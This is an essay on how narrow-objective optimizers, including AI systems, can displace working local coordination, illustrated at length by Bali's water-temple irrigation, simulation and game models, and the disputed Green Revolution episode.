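# Risks of AI optimizers displacing decentralized coordination systems that already work

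## What it means for an optimizer to displace local coordination

People who share a river, a fishing ground or a workplace often coordinate their decisions through customs, meetings and local knowledge, without a central office in charge. Rice farmers in Bali managed their irrigation this way for centuries. *Bali's ancient rice terraces* (Gandica, Lansing and colleagues, 2021) recounts how, in the 1970s, planners took over the irrigation schedules and told each farmer to plant new high-yielding rice as often as possible. Harvests rose at first, but within two years agricultural and irrigation workers reported "chaos in water scheduling" and "explosions of pest populations". Researchers dispute how much of the damage the planting order caused, but the episode illustrates how a planner with a narrow goal, whether a person or an AI system, could take over decisions that people already coordinate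 well and destroy something that nobody had thought to measure.

An optimizer, in this discussion, is a person, an agency such as a ministry, or an AI system that chooses actions to raise a stated measure, such as tonnes of rice per year. A large language model on its own may not be an optimizer. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi point out that using optimization to set a model's parameters during training does not make the finished model an optimizer. The model becomes part of one when a firm or an agency uses it to raise a measure. A narrow objective is a measure that leaves out effects that matter to the people concerned. Tonnes of rice is narrow because it leaves out, among other things, who gets the water.

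Local coordination means that people in a place adjust their decisions to one another's without a central planner setting them. The term covers both formal bodies that users run themselves, such as a farmers' water association, and unspoken habits. Farrell and Shalizi quote the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1965 that explicit central coordination may be only a small part of all coordination, and that much of the rest happens as people adjust to one another. This adjustment often draws on tacit knowledge, which people use but have not put into words or data. Many of the best-studied cases concern a common-pool resource, meaning one that is hard to fence off and that each use reduces, such as a river or fish stock.

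### The argument in steps

The worry about optimizers runs as follows:

1. The existing arrangement does several jobs at once.
2. The optimizer's measure covers one of those jobs.
3. The optimizer changes what people do.
4. The jobs outside the measure go undone.
5. The loss shows late, and by then people cannot easily go back.

Optimizing a narrow measure leads to neglected jobs partly as a matter of logic, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values every attribute of the world, but a machine's objective covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. They prove that if the machine's optimization settles at a final state, every attribute outside the objective ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the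 machine could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the objective, and score higher, so it would not yet have settled.

Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers measure only revenue and engagement. Suppose each attribute starts at 4 and cannot fall below 0.

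| Stage | Measured attributes | Omitted attributes | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| Spare resources used up | 11.7 | 8.0 | 19.7 |
| Optimization complete | 14.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 |

The measured score rises throughout, while the true value rises and then falls below its starting point. The final value of 14.1 is a loss only because the group began at 16. If each attribute had started at 3, for a total of 12, the same crude optimizer would have left everyone better off. The loss comes late only because the group had spare resources at the start. A group already using all its resources in a balanced way would lose from the first step.

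The theorem is a limited guide to villages and firms. In the model, the person can change the world only through the machine, whereas farmers can keep doing an unmeasured job themselves if the new regime allows it. The model also keeps the measure fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who revises the objective at intervals can end up better off, though that requires noticing what has been lost. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects the underlying problem, which is older than AI, with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure drifts away from its goal once people optimize for it, and with economists' work on employers who can reward only what they can observe.

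The other steps are factual claims, and any of them can be false in a given place. An old arrangement may do only one job, or do it badly. If it does several, they may conflict. Galesic explains in *Evolving Centralized Institutions from the Bottom Up* that Balinese farmers who all plant at once risk running short of water, while farmers who stagger their planting give pests a continuous supply of food. An outsider who sees only the water problem will think staggered planting is the obvious solution.

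It is easier to check what the optimizer's measure covers, because somebody wrote it down. But *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that groups never fully specify the tasks they hand out, and that workers fill the gaps with common sense, norms and a feel for the situation. An AI system trained on data that omit this context may optimize the task exactly as given. If so, an instruction that did little harm when an experienced irrigation officer carried it out could do much more harm when software does.

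Optimizers change the behaviour of the people around them, but standard methods of building AI systems tend to assume they don't. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem formally. Designers usually treat the probability of moving from state *s* to state *s′* after action *a*, written *P*(*s′*|*s*,*a*), as fixed. Once the system is in use, other people and institutions respond to it, and the probability comes to depend on the system's own policy. A scheduler that learned from records of farmers who cooperated may then face farmers who have stopped, so it can leave things worse even if it meets its specification perfectly.

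The claim that losses come late and last long is the least certain. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that organizations that replace people with AI see the savings immediately but the missing skill only later. Trivedi and colleagues explain why recovery may be hard. Most coordination problems have more than one stable outcome, and people who have settled into a bad one may find it difficult or impossible to leave because habits and infrastructure have formed around it. A farmer who returns to the old calendar gains nothing unless the neighbours do too. These are reasons to expect losses to persist, but a village that still remembers its rules might restore them in a season, and only case histories can show how often losses last.

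### Override and bypass

People can stop following a shared local arrangement in two ways. In an override, an authority orders them to follow the optimizer's decision instead, as the planners did in Bali. In a bypass, people leave without being ordered to, because an alternative suits each of them better, and the arrangement decays.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a bypass mathematically, and MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarizes the mechanism. When people study a problem, they usually learn both facts about their own situation and general knowledge that adds to a stock everyone can use. An AI agent that handles the problem for them weakens their reason to learn at all. Each person may be content with the result, but people stop adding to the common stock, and in the extreme case society's useful general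 knowledge gradually disappears. The outcome depends on whether AI replaces human learning or makes it more productive. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge evidence for the second possibility too, including AI's part in protein design, so their model describes a possible danger without establishing that it is the usual result.

Bypassing a coordination system can harm people other than those who leave it. *A situated agent-based model to reveal irrigators' options behind their actions* (2022) simulates an old collective canal in southern France whose users take water in daily slots. When the simulated irrigators drop the slots, they have more choice about when to irrigate, but the plots furthest downstream lose their irrigation. The inherited rules may still be improvable. In the same simulations, an 8-day rotation seemed to work better than the existing 10-day one, and using slots only when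 the river runs low also looked workable.

An override is easier to contest than a bypass. An identifiable office issues it on a known date, so people know whom to petition, and the office can withdraw the order. An override also tends to provoke opposition. Trivedi and colleagues argue that coordination lasts only while the participants accept it, and that people who come to see it as illegitimate resist, work around it or withdraw. A bypass gives less warning. Everyone who leaves the local system has chosen to, often for good reason, and stopping them would mean denying them a tool they prefer. But their consent doesn't extend to people who were affected without being consulted, such as the farmer at the end of the canal.

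### Two older arguments about planners and users

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) explains why someone planning a whole economy centrally is likely to miss useful knowledge. Hayek granted that experts may command scientific knowledge best, but much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a machine that stands idle or a steamer with room for more cargo. To compile statistics, an office has to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and a decision may depend on exactly those differences. Hayek concluded that a planner must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot". That person still needs some knowledge of what everyone else is doing, which Hayek expected prices to provide. When tin grows scarce, its price rises, and users economize without knowing why. Where neighbours on a canal have no price for water at a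 particular hour, Hayek's argument about knowledge still applies but his argument about markets does not, and meetings and customs must convey the information instead.

The biologist Garrett Hardin gave the best-known reason to doubt that users can manage a shared resource on their own. In his 1968 account of a common pasture, each herder gains the whole benefit of an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage, so all of them add animals until the pasture fails. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom answered in 1990 with evidence from irrigation systems, fisheries, forests and groundwater basins. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) distinguishes Hardin's model of open access, where anyone may take anything, from the resources Ostrom studied, which bounded communities govern by their own rules, in some cases for centuries. Hardin later narrowed his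 claim, writing in Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons* that an "unmanaged commons" ends in ruin. Ostrom found that long-lived arrangements tend to share eight features. They have clear boundaries and rules that suit local conditions. Most of the users can take part in changing the rules, and those who monitor compliance answer to the users. Penalties start small, disputes are easy to settle, and outside authorities respect the users' right to organize. Larger systems organize these arrangements in nested layers. An optimizer that overrides such an arrangement directly undermines the users' right to organize and their say over the rules. It can displace local coordination only where users have established some, and Ostrom did not claim that they always succeed.

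### What AI changes

Ministries and companies displaced local arrangements long before AI, and AI could make the problem worse or better. One reason for concern is speed. Trivedi and colleagues note that an AI system can make a change in days that would take an organization months, while laws, skills and customs adjust over weeks, months or years. Slow reform gives people time to notice that a job isn't getting done and complain, but a system that revises its schedule every week may have changed it again before the first complaint arrives.

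Scale also matters, because one blind spot would recur in many places if a large share of humanity got its information from the same model, which Acemoglu (2023) finds easy to imagine. According to Farrell and Shalizi, such blind spots are likely in rare situations, because training a statistical model for good average performance means accepting worse performance in those situations, and the model may give no sign that it is in one. A human official who meets an odd case can use it to rethink the rule, while an automated system may apply the boundary it has already learned. An example of an odd case is a canal with an unusual rotation, kept for reasons peculiar to one valley.

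However, AI can take in far more local detail than Hayek's planners could. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI favours central control, and they list three ways it captures this detail. It turns paper archives and operating records into searchable data. It picks up know-how experts cannot put into words by learning from traces of their work, such as transcripts and eye movements. It also finds patterns no person could have listed, for instance in fraud detection. They suggest that Walmart's analysts, working from detailed sales data, may now know more about surplus stock or a customer's taste in ice cream than the local shopkeeper does. Even Farrell and Shalizi, who doubt that AI can replace bureaucracy, accept that language models can join up information scattered across an organization's files and so ease the problem Hayek described.

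Acemoglu draws the opposite conclusion from Hayek's essay, arguing that if such knowledge cannot enter into statistics, even an all-powerful language model could not handle it. This goes too far, because firms can now record idle machines and spare cargo space, which were among Hayek's own examples. Knowledge is harder to capture when it leaves no record, or a record of only the outcome. Satellite images can show which Balinese fields are growing, flooded or drained, but a planner with only those images cannot learn what the farmers agreed at their last meeting or who gave way.

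## How Bali's water temples coordinate planting

Rice farmers in Bali flood and drain their hillside terraces over the growing season. To supply the water, they build a weir, a low dam that diverts part of a river into a tunnel. The tunnel comes out lower down, sometimes more than a kilometre away, and canals carry the water from there to the top of a block of terraces. The water moves by gravity alone, so the farmers nearest the source get it first.

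Farmers who share a source of irrigation water belong to an association called a subak. SES Library's *Balinese Subak Irrigation System*, which draws on an account by the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, describes one that had 455 members in the late 1950s. Owning a plot made a farmer a member, so someone with land in two places belonged to two subaks. The members elected a head, and each had one vote regardless of how much land they owned. They paid fees based on the size of their holding and joined in large repairs, such as rebuilding the weir. The subak paid 160 of its members to maintain the canals, and these workers could fine anyone who broke its rules. The subak had several of the features that Ostrom found in long-lived arrangements, including clear boundaries and monitors who answer to the users.

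Subaks that share water meet at a water temple to agree on their planting schedules. *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback* (Lansing and Miller, 2004) gives an example from the Petanu river in southern Bali. One weir there waters 100 hectares farmed by a single subak. Another weir, a few kilometres downstream, waters 350 hectares farmed by ten subaks. Those ten are divided between two temples, one for each main block of terraces, but all also belong to a larger temple for the whole system. Their representatives meet there once a year to choose a cropping pattern.

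Accounts differ on how much the priests decide. *The Blind Spot in the Green Revolution*, a teaching case by Wei, Burnside and Che-Castaldo, says that priests set the irrigation schedules after consulting farmers downstream, and that the high priest of the temple at Mount Batur's crater lake has the final say over water. *Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces* (Lansing, Thurner and colleagues, 2017) reports that subak meetings choose schedules by consensus, and that elected heads negotiate when several subaks share water. Both accounts draw on fieldwork by the anthropologist Stephen Lansing, who co-wrote the second, so the second is probably closer to ordinary practice, with the priests settling disputes. The difference matters because a priest who set everyone's schedule would be a kind of central planner.

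Balinese farmers call it *kerta masa*, or "good timing", when they agree to synchronize their irrigation. They call it *tulak sumur*, or "reject the wellspring", when everyone plants at will, which favours those upstream. Lansing and colleagues measured the flow of water through ten subaks that practised *kerta masa* and found that it perfectly matched the schedules the farmers had agreed at their meetings.

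### Why planting dates matter

A planting schedule has to balance the water shortages that come from planting at the same time against the pests that come from staggered planting. Water is scarcest at the start, when farmers have to soak dry ground.

The pests include insects, rats and plant diseases. Farmers can starve them with a synchronized fallow, leaving neighbouring fields empty at the same time. A farmer who does this alone achieves little, because the pests return from the fields nearby. Lansing and Miller cite field data in which pests took about 1% of the crop when farmers synchronized their harvests and more than 50% when they cropped continually. Farmers who staggered their planting by a few weeks but still left a fallow would presumably have losses between these two extremes.

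The schedule also helps fertilize the soil. According to SES Library, draining a terrace releases potassium, flooding it releases phosphorus, and algae in the standing water fix nitrogen.

### A game with two farmers

Getting upstream farmers to cooperate is the hard part, since they could simply take the water. Lansing and Miller use a game between two farmers, one upstream of the other, to explain why the upstream farmer might cooperate anyway. Each farmer picks one of two planting dates, and a perfect harvest is worth 1. If they plant on the same date, there is too little water for both, and the downstream farmer loses a share δ of the crop. If they plant on different dates, pests move between the fields and each farmer loses a share ρ.

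Suppose δ is 0.4 and ρ is 0.3.

| Arrangement | Upstream harvest | Downstream harvest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant at different times | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| Plant together, upstream farmer takes all the water needed | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| Plant together, upstream farmer gives up 0.12 of the crop to share water | 0.88 | 0.72 | 1.60 |

Planting together produces more rice, because a shortage of water hurts one farmer while pests hurt both. In general, the total harvest is 2 − δ when the farmers plant together and 2 − 2ρ when they don't, so planting together produces more whenever ρ is greater than δ/2. But the downstream farmer loses δ by planting together and ρ by planting apart, and so prefers to plant together only when ρ is greater than δ. Here the downstream farmer gets 0.60 by planting together and 0.70 by planting apart, and will try to avoid the upstream farmer's date, while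 the upstream farmer tries to match the downstream farmer's.

With these numbers, the game has no stable outcome in which both farmers settle on a date. In the only equilibrium, where neither farmer can do better by changing strategy alone, each chooses a date at random. They then plant together half the time, and their expected total harvest is 1.5. Under Lansing and Miller's payoffs, planting together raises the total once ρ exceeds δ/2, but with these numbers it lowers the downstream farmer's harvest from an expected 0.65 to 0.60. This contradicts the 2017 claim by Lansing and colleagues that both farmers get better harvests by cooperating above that threshold.

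The upstream farmer can solve this problem by letting more water through and so taking on part of the water loss, which Lansing and Miller assume is possible. If the upstream farmer gives up at least 0.10 of the crop, the downstream farmer no longer gains by planting at a different time. The upstream farmer expects 0.85 from choosing a planting time at random, so giving up less than 0.15 is still worthwhile. As ρ falls towards δ/2, the upstream farmer has to bear more of the loss to keep the downstream farmer willing to plant at the same time, until the two split it equally.

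A temple could do two different jobs in this game. When ρ exceeds δ, both farmers want to plant at the same time and two dates are equally good, so they only need someone to choose one. Lansing and Miller point out that a temple can do that without any power to punish, because each farmer gains by following the decision. When ρ lies between δ/2 and δ, the farmers need trust or some penalty as well as an agreed date, because the upstream farmer could take back the promised water once the downstream crop is planted. Within a subak, fines and lifelong ties between neighbours supply both trust and penalties. Much of the temples' coordination is between subaks, where Lansing and Miller note that such ties are usually missing.

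In this game, worse pests can mean more rice. If ρ rises from 0.3 to 0.5, planting together becomes stable and the total harvest rises from an expected 1.5 to 1.6, although the downstream farmer ends up slightly worse off. Conversely, an effective pesticide would be a bypass, because it would lower ρ and weaken the upstream farmer's reason to share water without anyone ordering the farmers to stop cooperating. SES Library reports that many Balinese farmers now use pesticides and that setting crop schedules to control pests has become a less important job for the subaks.

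Better seed alone would not have the same effect, because multiplying every harvest in the game by the same number does not change either farmer's preferences. But Lansing and Miller add that high-yielding varieties tend to be more vulnerable to pests, which would make coordination more valuable.

### What the farmers said

If the game describes Bali correctly, upstream farmers should worry more about pests and downstream farmers more about water. Lansing's team tested this in 1998 by asking 150 farmers in ten subaks which problem was worse. In each subak, they chose five farmers at random from the upper part, five from the middle and five from the lower part.

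Within the subaks, farmers in the upper part named pests and water about equally often, while those in the middle and lower parts almost all named water. The contrast was sharper between subaks. Six of the ten formed three pairs in which one subak got most of its water from the other. In those pairs, farmers in the upstream subaks mostly named pests, and those in the downstream subaks mostly named water.

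The answers support the game's assumptions about which losses affect which farmers, but they don't show that upstream farmers share water because they fear pests. Lansing and Miller also describe videotapes of monthly meetings between the heads of fourteen subaks, which are better evidence of that motive. Upstream heads were more willing to synchronize planting when they thought pests were a threat. As the game predicts, the subaks synchronized more in years of heavy pest damage and split into smaller groups in years of light rain.

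### The simulation of 172 subaks

In 1993 Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer published a computer model of all 172 subaks along the Oos and Petanu rivers. As Wei and colleagues describe it, Kremer first worked out how rainfall turned into stream flow in each of 12 catchment basins. He then placed the subaks in the network of rivers, weirs and temples, and added data on their size, their crops, and how fast pests breed and spread. For any set of planting schedules, the model calculated river flow, water demand, rice growth and pest numbers month by month, and used these to calculate each subak's harvest.

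To check the model, Kremer entered real rainfall and the schedules the subaks had followed, then compared the predicted harvests with the actual ones. Lansing and Miller give the correlation as about 0.90 across two harvests in 1989. That is a good fit, but it gives less assurance about schedules that farmers had not used, such as a single planting date for the entire watershed.

Lansing and Kremer then kept the environment the same and changed only how widely the subaks coordinated. *Old Ways Restored after 'Experts' Fail*, a 1994 *Boston Globe* article, counts seven arrangements, ranging from one shared schedule to 172 separate ones. Wei and colleagues describe four of them:

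- Each subak picks its own schedule at random.
- All 172 subaks follow the same schedule.
- Half the subaks plant a month after the other half.
- Subaks plant in clusters that match the real water temples.

Harvests were largest when subaks planted in temple clusters. When each subak planted independently, pests spread and the average harvest was 4.9 tonnes per hectare. When they all planted together, pests declined but the subaks competed for the same water. The temple clusters were large enough to starve pests and small enough that different clusters needed water at different times.

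This comparison shows that the temples coordinated at a useful scale, but it doesn't explain how the Balinese found that scale. So Lansing and Kremer ran another simulation without temples. Each subak began with a random schedule. After each simulated year, it looked at its four closest neighbours and, if any had a better harvest, copied the schedule of the best one. Average harvests rose from 4.9 to 8.6 tonnes per hectare. Within ten simulated years, the subaks settled into stable clusters that looked very much like the real temple groups.

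Lansing and Miller later varied the level of pest damage in the same model. With little damage, only a few adjacent subaks coordinated. At realistic levels, large blocks of coordinating subaks formed along the tributaries. Raising the damage further changed the pattern only slightly, because the subaks had already made most of the available gains.

Harvests in the simulation also became more equal as cooperation spread, which might help prevent envy from breaking it up. Some field evidence supports this. In a survey of 40 farmers in the Petanu watershed, 97% thought their harvest was about the same as that of others in their subak, and yields measured on test plots were typically within 5% of one another. But the farmers' answers about other subaks varied much more, so the survey provides little evidence about equality across a watershed.

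Lansing told the Santa Fe Institute, where he is an external professor, that in repeated simulations it was "almost impossible not to grow" a temple network. Janssen (2007) reached a more cautious conclusion in *Coordination in Irrigation Systems*, after changing the original model's assumptions to see whether the subaks would still organize themselves. Their ability to do so was sensitive to how pests behaved and how the simulated subaks made decisions. Copying a successful neighbour can therefore produce good coordination, but a different pest or a different way of choosing may prevent it. Janssen also released a version of the copying experiment, *Lansing-Kremer model of the Balinese irrigation system* (2014), which others can use to test this.

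Janssen's result weakens the claim that self-organization was bound to happen in Bali. It has less bearing on whether the temple schedules worked, because the comparison of different scales did not depend on the subaks finding those schedules by copying. Unlike the simulated subaks, real ones also hold long discussions, remember bad years and can bargain over water.

### A simpler model with four planting schedules

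Lansing and colleagues stripped the problem down further in 2017. Their model leaves out the rivers and temples and places 10,000 farms on a square grid, or lattice, of 100 by 100. It runs as follows:

1. Each farmer starts with one of four planting schedules, chosen at random.
2. The model calculates every farmer's harvest, subtracting losses from pests and from water shortage.
3. Each farmer looks at the four nearest neighbours and copies the schedule of the one with the best harvest.
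4. A few farmers switch schedule at random, because some real farmers don't conform.
5. The cycle repeats until harvests stop rising.

The formula for a farmer's harvest is

H = 5 − a/(0.1 + f_p) − b·f_w

The 5 is the harvest with no losses. The term f_p is the share of farmers within two grid squares who follow the same schedule, and pest losses shrink as it grows. The term f_w is the share of all farmers on the grid who follow that schedule, and as it grows, more people need water at the same time. The numbers a and b set how serious pests and water shortage are. Lansing and colleagues used a = 0.5 and b = 9.6 in one of their main simulations.

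With those values, three simple arrangements give very different harvests. The random mix is calculated for a farmer with an average number of matching neighbours, and the patches with each schedule covering a quarter of the land.

| Arrangement | f_p | f_w | Pest loss | Water loss | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One schedule for everyone | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 9.60 | −5.05 |
| Random mix of four schedules | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.43 | 2.40 | 1.17 |
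| Inside a large patch, with four schedules in use | 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 2.40 | 2.15 |

A harvest can't be negative, so the first figure means only that the crop fails. An optimizer set to minimize pest damage would choose this result, because no arrangement loses less to pests than a single schedule for everyone.

An optimizer that minimized only water loss would fail in a less obvious way. It would correctly split the farmers evenly among the four schedules, but its objective wouldn't favor large patches over a random mix, because both have exactly the same water loss. Farmers in the patches harvest almost twice as much because they lose less to pests.

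The copying farmers do better because their harvests reflect both losses. Patches form quickly, and average harvests come close to their maximum after about ten cycles, or five years at two crops a year. As in Janssen's test, the results depend on how farmers decide. Harvests also rise fast if farmers copy what most of their neighbours do, but they end up lower if farmers copy a neighbour at random and don't improve if farmers copy the minority.

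The resulting pattern depends on the balance between pests and water. If water is plentiful, the whole grid ends up on one schedule. If water stress is high enough, with b more than about 20 times a, the grid breaks into many small patches. If water stress is somewhat lower, the farms sort themselves into four large quadrants after thousands of cycles. Near the boundary between those last two cases, patches of many different sizes appear, and their sizes follow a power law, with many small patches and few large ones.

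Lansing and colleagues looked for the same pattern in satellite images of six rice-growing regions of Bali. Colour in the images shows whether a field is growing, ready for harvest, flooded or drained. In the Gianyar region, the number of patches above a given size roughly halved each time that size doubled. The model produces nearly the same distribution when b is about 20 times a. It also reproduces how the schedules of two fields become less alike the farther apart they are.

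The striking match is consistent with farmers balancing pests against water, but other processes could have left similar patches. Lansing and colleagues acknowledge that power laws have many causes and that patches of dryland vegetation often follow them too. The match is also weaker evidence because they tuned the model to Bali and didn't measure a and b in the fields. The ratio at which the pattern appears moves between about 14 and 24 when they change the constant 0.1 in the formula.

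The model also covers a smaller area than some descriptions suggest. On Bali's porous volcanic slopes, groundwater refills a river within a kilometre or two downstream of a weir that diverts all its water. The coordination that Lansing and colleagues call "global" spans a group of subaks that share water and whose leaders can meet face to face. Their results may not hold on a desert river, where taking water upstream may leave farmers short far downstream.

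### What a well-informed planner could do

In an announcement of the 2017 results from the research institute IIASA (2017), Lansing said that the best arrangement arises "without central planners or coordination". That is true of the simulated farmers, who never meet, but real Balinese farmers coordinate deliberately and often. The model shows that they might have reached a similar pattern without temples, but it doesn't show that a central planner would have done worse.

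A planner who knew the whole formula could give nearly every farm a harvest of 2.15 by dividing the grid into four equal blocks, each with its own schedule. That is slightly better than the irregular patches that the copying farmers form, because fewer farms would border a different schedule. Gandica and colleagues provide part of what such a planner would need by expressing the trade-off between pests and water as a single function for the whole landscape. The patterns they derive from it have patch sizes like those in Bali. They think it plausible that farmers with a thousand years of practice had come close to the best arrangement, which would leave a planner little to improve.

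A planner would have trouble getting the information it needs, because a real valley isn't a uniform grid and the severity of pests and water shortage changes from year to year. The simulated farmers respond only to the harvests around them and never learn a or b. A planner would have to estimate both and notice when they changed, though better sensors and models could make that easier.

Even a perfect estimate of the total harvest would not show how the farmers divide a shortage. In the two-farmer game, planting together yields a total of 1.6 whether or not the upstream farmer shares water. With sharing, the upstream farmer gets 0.88 and the downstream farmer gets 0.72. Without it, they get 1.00 and 0.60. A planner who maximized total harvest would have no reason to prefer the first division, but the downstream farmer will agree to plant together only if the upstream farmer shares.

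## What the Green Revolution did in Bali, and what it proves

In the 1970s, planners began directing Bali's farmers to maximize the total harvest, an objective set by Indonesia's government. The government needed more rice for a growing population, according to *Balinese rice production*, an entry by Schill, Ran and Ospina in a database of large changes in ecosystems. It turned to the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crop varieties grown with chemical fertilizers and pesticides. The Asian Development Bank, which lends to governments in the region, supplied consultants.

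According to *Blind Beliefs in Bali* (Lansing and Puranam, 2021), the consultants had learned that farmers synchronized their irrigation through temple rituals and that most regions harvested two crops of native rice a year. To raise output, they recommended that farmers switch to higher-yielding varieties and plant more often, since those varieties also ripened sooner. The Ministry of Agriculture adopted both recommendations and set up competitions for the best harvests. The Bank launched an engineering project with a new irrigation schedule to match the faster rice. The modernization scheme cost $54 million, according to SBE Nuggets' *Balinese Water Temples Withstand the Tests of Time and Technology*, a page from the US National Science Foundation.

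It is unclear how much choice farmers had. Lansing and Puranam write that officials strongly discouraged planting by the temple schedules. *Old Ways Restored after 'Experts' Fail* reports that the provincial government required farmers to abandon them, and SES Library adds that farmers paid fines if they grew native rice or failed to plant two or three times a year. But farmers could buy fertilizer and pesticide at subsidized prices, and the new rice earned them cash. The programme mainly overrode farmers' choices, though some would probably have left the temple schedules without any order.

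By 1977 the new varieties covered 70% of southern Bali's rice land, and farmers had stopped coordinating their irrigation. Harvests improved at first, but field workers began to report disrupted water schedules and pest outbreaks. Planners and consultants attributed the problems to coincidence. They told farmers to spray more pesticide and keep planting as often as they could, and the pests and water shortages got worse. Plant breeders supplied new resistant strains, but other insects and viruses attacked them.

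Farmers asked officials to let the temples schedule irrigation again, but according to SBE Nuggets, the officials scolded them for religious conservatism. Lansing and Puranam report that harvests began to recover only when farmers returned to synchronized planting of their own accord. The Bank's final evaluation team concluded that replacing the old system with a "high technology and bureaucratic solution" had been "the major factor behind the yield and cropped area declines" between 1982 and 1985.

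The farmers did not return to the old rice. By January 1994, Lansing was showing farmers and officials a prototype computer program meant to fit the new varieties into coordinated schedules across a watershed. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization funded the program.

Most of this account comes from Lansing, whose research the National Science Foundation funded. Later summaries, such as *Relating traditional and academic ecological knowledge*, rely on his 1991 book, *Priests and Programmers*. The Bank's evaluation is stronger evidence because in it the Bank admitted a costly mistake of its own. But the evaluators may have taken their explanation from Lansing, who had argued the temples' case to the Bank for years. Its staff began to listen after he and Kremer built their simulation.

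### Why the planners missed the temples' work

The consultants knew that rituals set the planting dates but did not know that the dates controlled pests. Lansing wrote in 1991 that the temples' powers had been "rather hazy for the Dutch" and were "entirely invisible to the planners" of the Green Revolution. FoAM's *Priests and programmers*, a set of reading notes on his book, reports his explanation that colonial administrators had classed the temples as religious institutions, and after that nobody looked for a practical function. The colonial archives nonetheless contained useful observations of one. Western agricultural scientists later dismissed the coordinated schedules as a "rice cult".

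The farmers could not easily have corrected the consultants. Lansing and Puranam doubt that any one farmer or priest could have explained the whole system, and think that anyone who tried would have used religious language that the consultants would not have taken seriously. Anthropologists needed years of fieldwork to put the explanation together. The knowledge was tacit in an unusual way, because farmers discussed pests and harvests openly at their monthly meetings, but nobody had written down how all their separate decisions fitted together.

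Still, an outsider who asked about pests could have learned a good deal. Mark Poffenberger and Mary Zurbuchen studied Balinese farming in the 1970s and reported in 1980 that farmers had traditionally timed their planting to stop insects from breeding continuously. They described the planting as staggered, while Lansing describes it as synchronized. These descriptions may be compatible, since farmers within each temple group planted together, but different groups planted at different times. The link between planting dates and pests had been published before harvests reached their low point.

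Bali is only partly a story about a narrow objective, though it is often told that way. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the measured score keeps rising, but in Bali the measured quantity, rice output, fell. The synchronized fallow controlled pests, which helped farmers grow more rice, so a planner who wanted only rice and understood the pests would have kept it. The planners failed by their own measure because they misunderstood how their actions affected it, and they then explained away the reports that could have corrected them.

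Other losses do fit the narrow-objective account. SES Library reports that farmers lost the reliable dry-season water their subaks had provided, soil fertility remains lower today, and some knowledge of traditional rice farming has been lost. The state's agricultural advisers know how to support only the high-yielding varieties. Harvests recovered after roughly a decade, but the damage to soil and knowledge, which the planners were not measuring, has lasted much longer.

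### Whether lost synchronization caused the outbreaks

Lansing's critics do not deny that pests surged after the new programme began, and they agree that subaks are old and that cultivators belonged to them regardless of rank. Lansing accepts that the pesticides killed the pests' natural enemies. He and his critics disagree about how much of the pest damage came from the loss of synchronized planting, whether the temples existed partly to control pests, and who directed irrigation before the Dutch conquest.

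The cause of the pest outbreaks is hard to identify because farmers got new seeds, fertilizers and pesticides, planted more often and stopped coordinating, all within a few years. The anthropologists Andrew Vayda and Daniel Falvo argue that Lansing blamed the loss of coordination without properly considering the other changes. Pesticides could have caused the outbreaks by killing the wasps and other predators that normally keep rice pests down. Lansing and Puranam themselves report that heavier spraying made the pests worse, which gives this explanation some support.

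Vayda also doubted that the old schedules had been needed to control the insects that did the damage. Hauser-Schäublin, an anthropologist at Göttingen, reports in *Comment on Lansing/de Vet’s paper* (2012) that Vayda observed that the two main insect pests after the Green Revolution, the green leafhopper and the brown planthopper, had been much less of a threat before it. Lansing and his colleague Thérèse de Vet replied in 2012 with colonial reports of rats and mice invading the fields. Hauser-Schäublin objects that this does not address Vayda's point. The objection is fair, because records of rats show that Balinese farmers had pests to control but provide little evidence about planthoppers. However, a working synchronized fallow would also explain why planthoppers were rare in earlier times.

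Outbreaks elsewhere in Indonesia are another problem for Lansing's argument, because the loss of Bali's temple schedules cannot explain infestations on other islands. A history of the country's rice programme from United Nations University describes severe planthopper outbreaks across Indonesia in the 1970s. The government released six resistant varieties in 1975 and 1976, but they had similar parentage and the insects quickly adapted to all of them. IR36, released in 1977 with a more complex genetic resistance, ended the outbreaks. Losing the temple schedules could still have made Bali's infestations worse, and farmers on other islands may also have given up fallows when they began to plant more often.

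The timing of Bali's troubles therefore matters, and the accounts differ. In Hinduism Today's *Bali's Water Temples Rescued by Computers* (1989), Lansing placed the irrigation chaos in the mid-1970s, and the *Boston Globe* article dates the infestations to the same years. Lansing and Puranam place the first reports of trouble a year or two after the early gains, in a passage that begins with the figure for 1977. The Bank's evaluators were explaining losses from 1982 to 1985. If the worst damage came in the mid-1970s, Bali suffered along with the rest of the country, and vulnerable varieties and heavy spraying may be enough to explain the damage there too. Losses in the early 1980s, after IR36 had ended the national outbreaks, are better evidence that something particular to Bali had gone wrong.

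### The field studies from Java

Vayda and Falvo also cited field studies that seem to count against synchronized planting. One compared brown planthoppers in adjacent synchronous and staggered paddies in Central Java between 1989 and 1991. The wasps that prey on planthoppers were more abundant in the staggered paddies, which suggests that a shared fallow starves the predators as well as the pests. Another study compared green leafhoppers in staggered and synchronous plots in Java and Bali. By the second generation, their numbers had increased in the synchronous plots.

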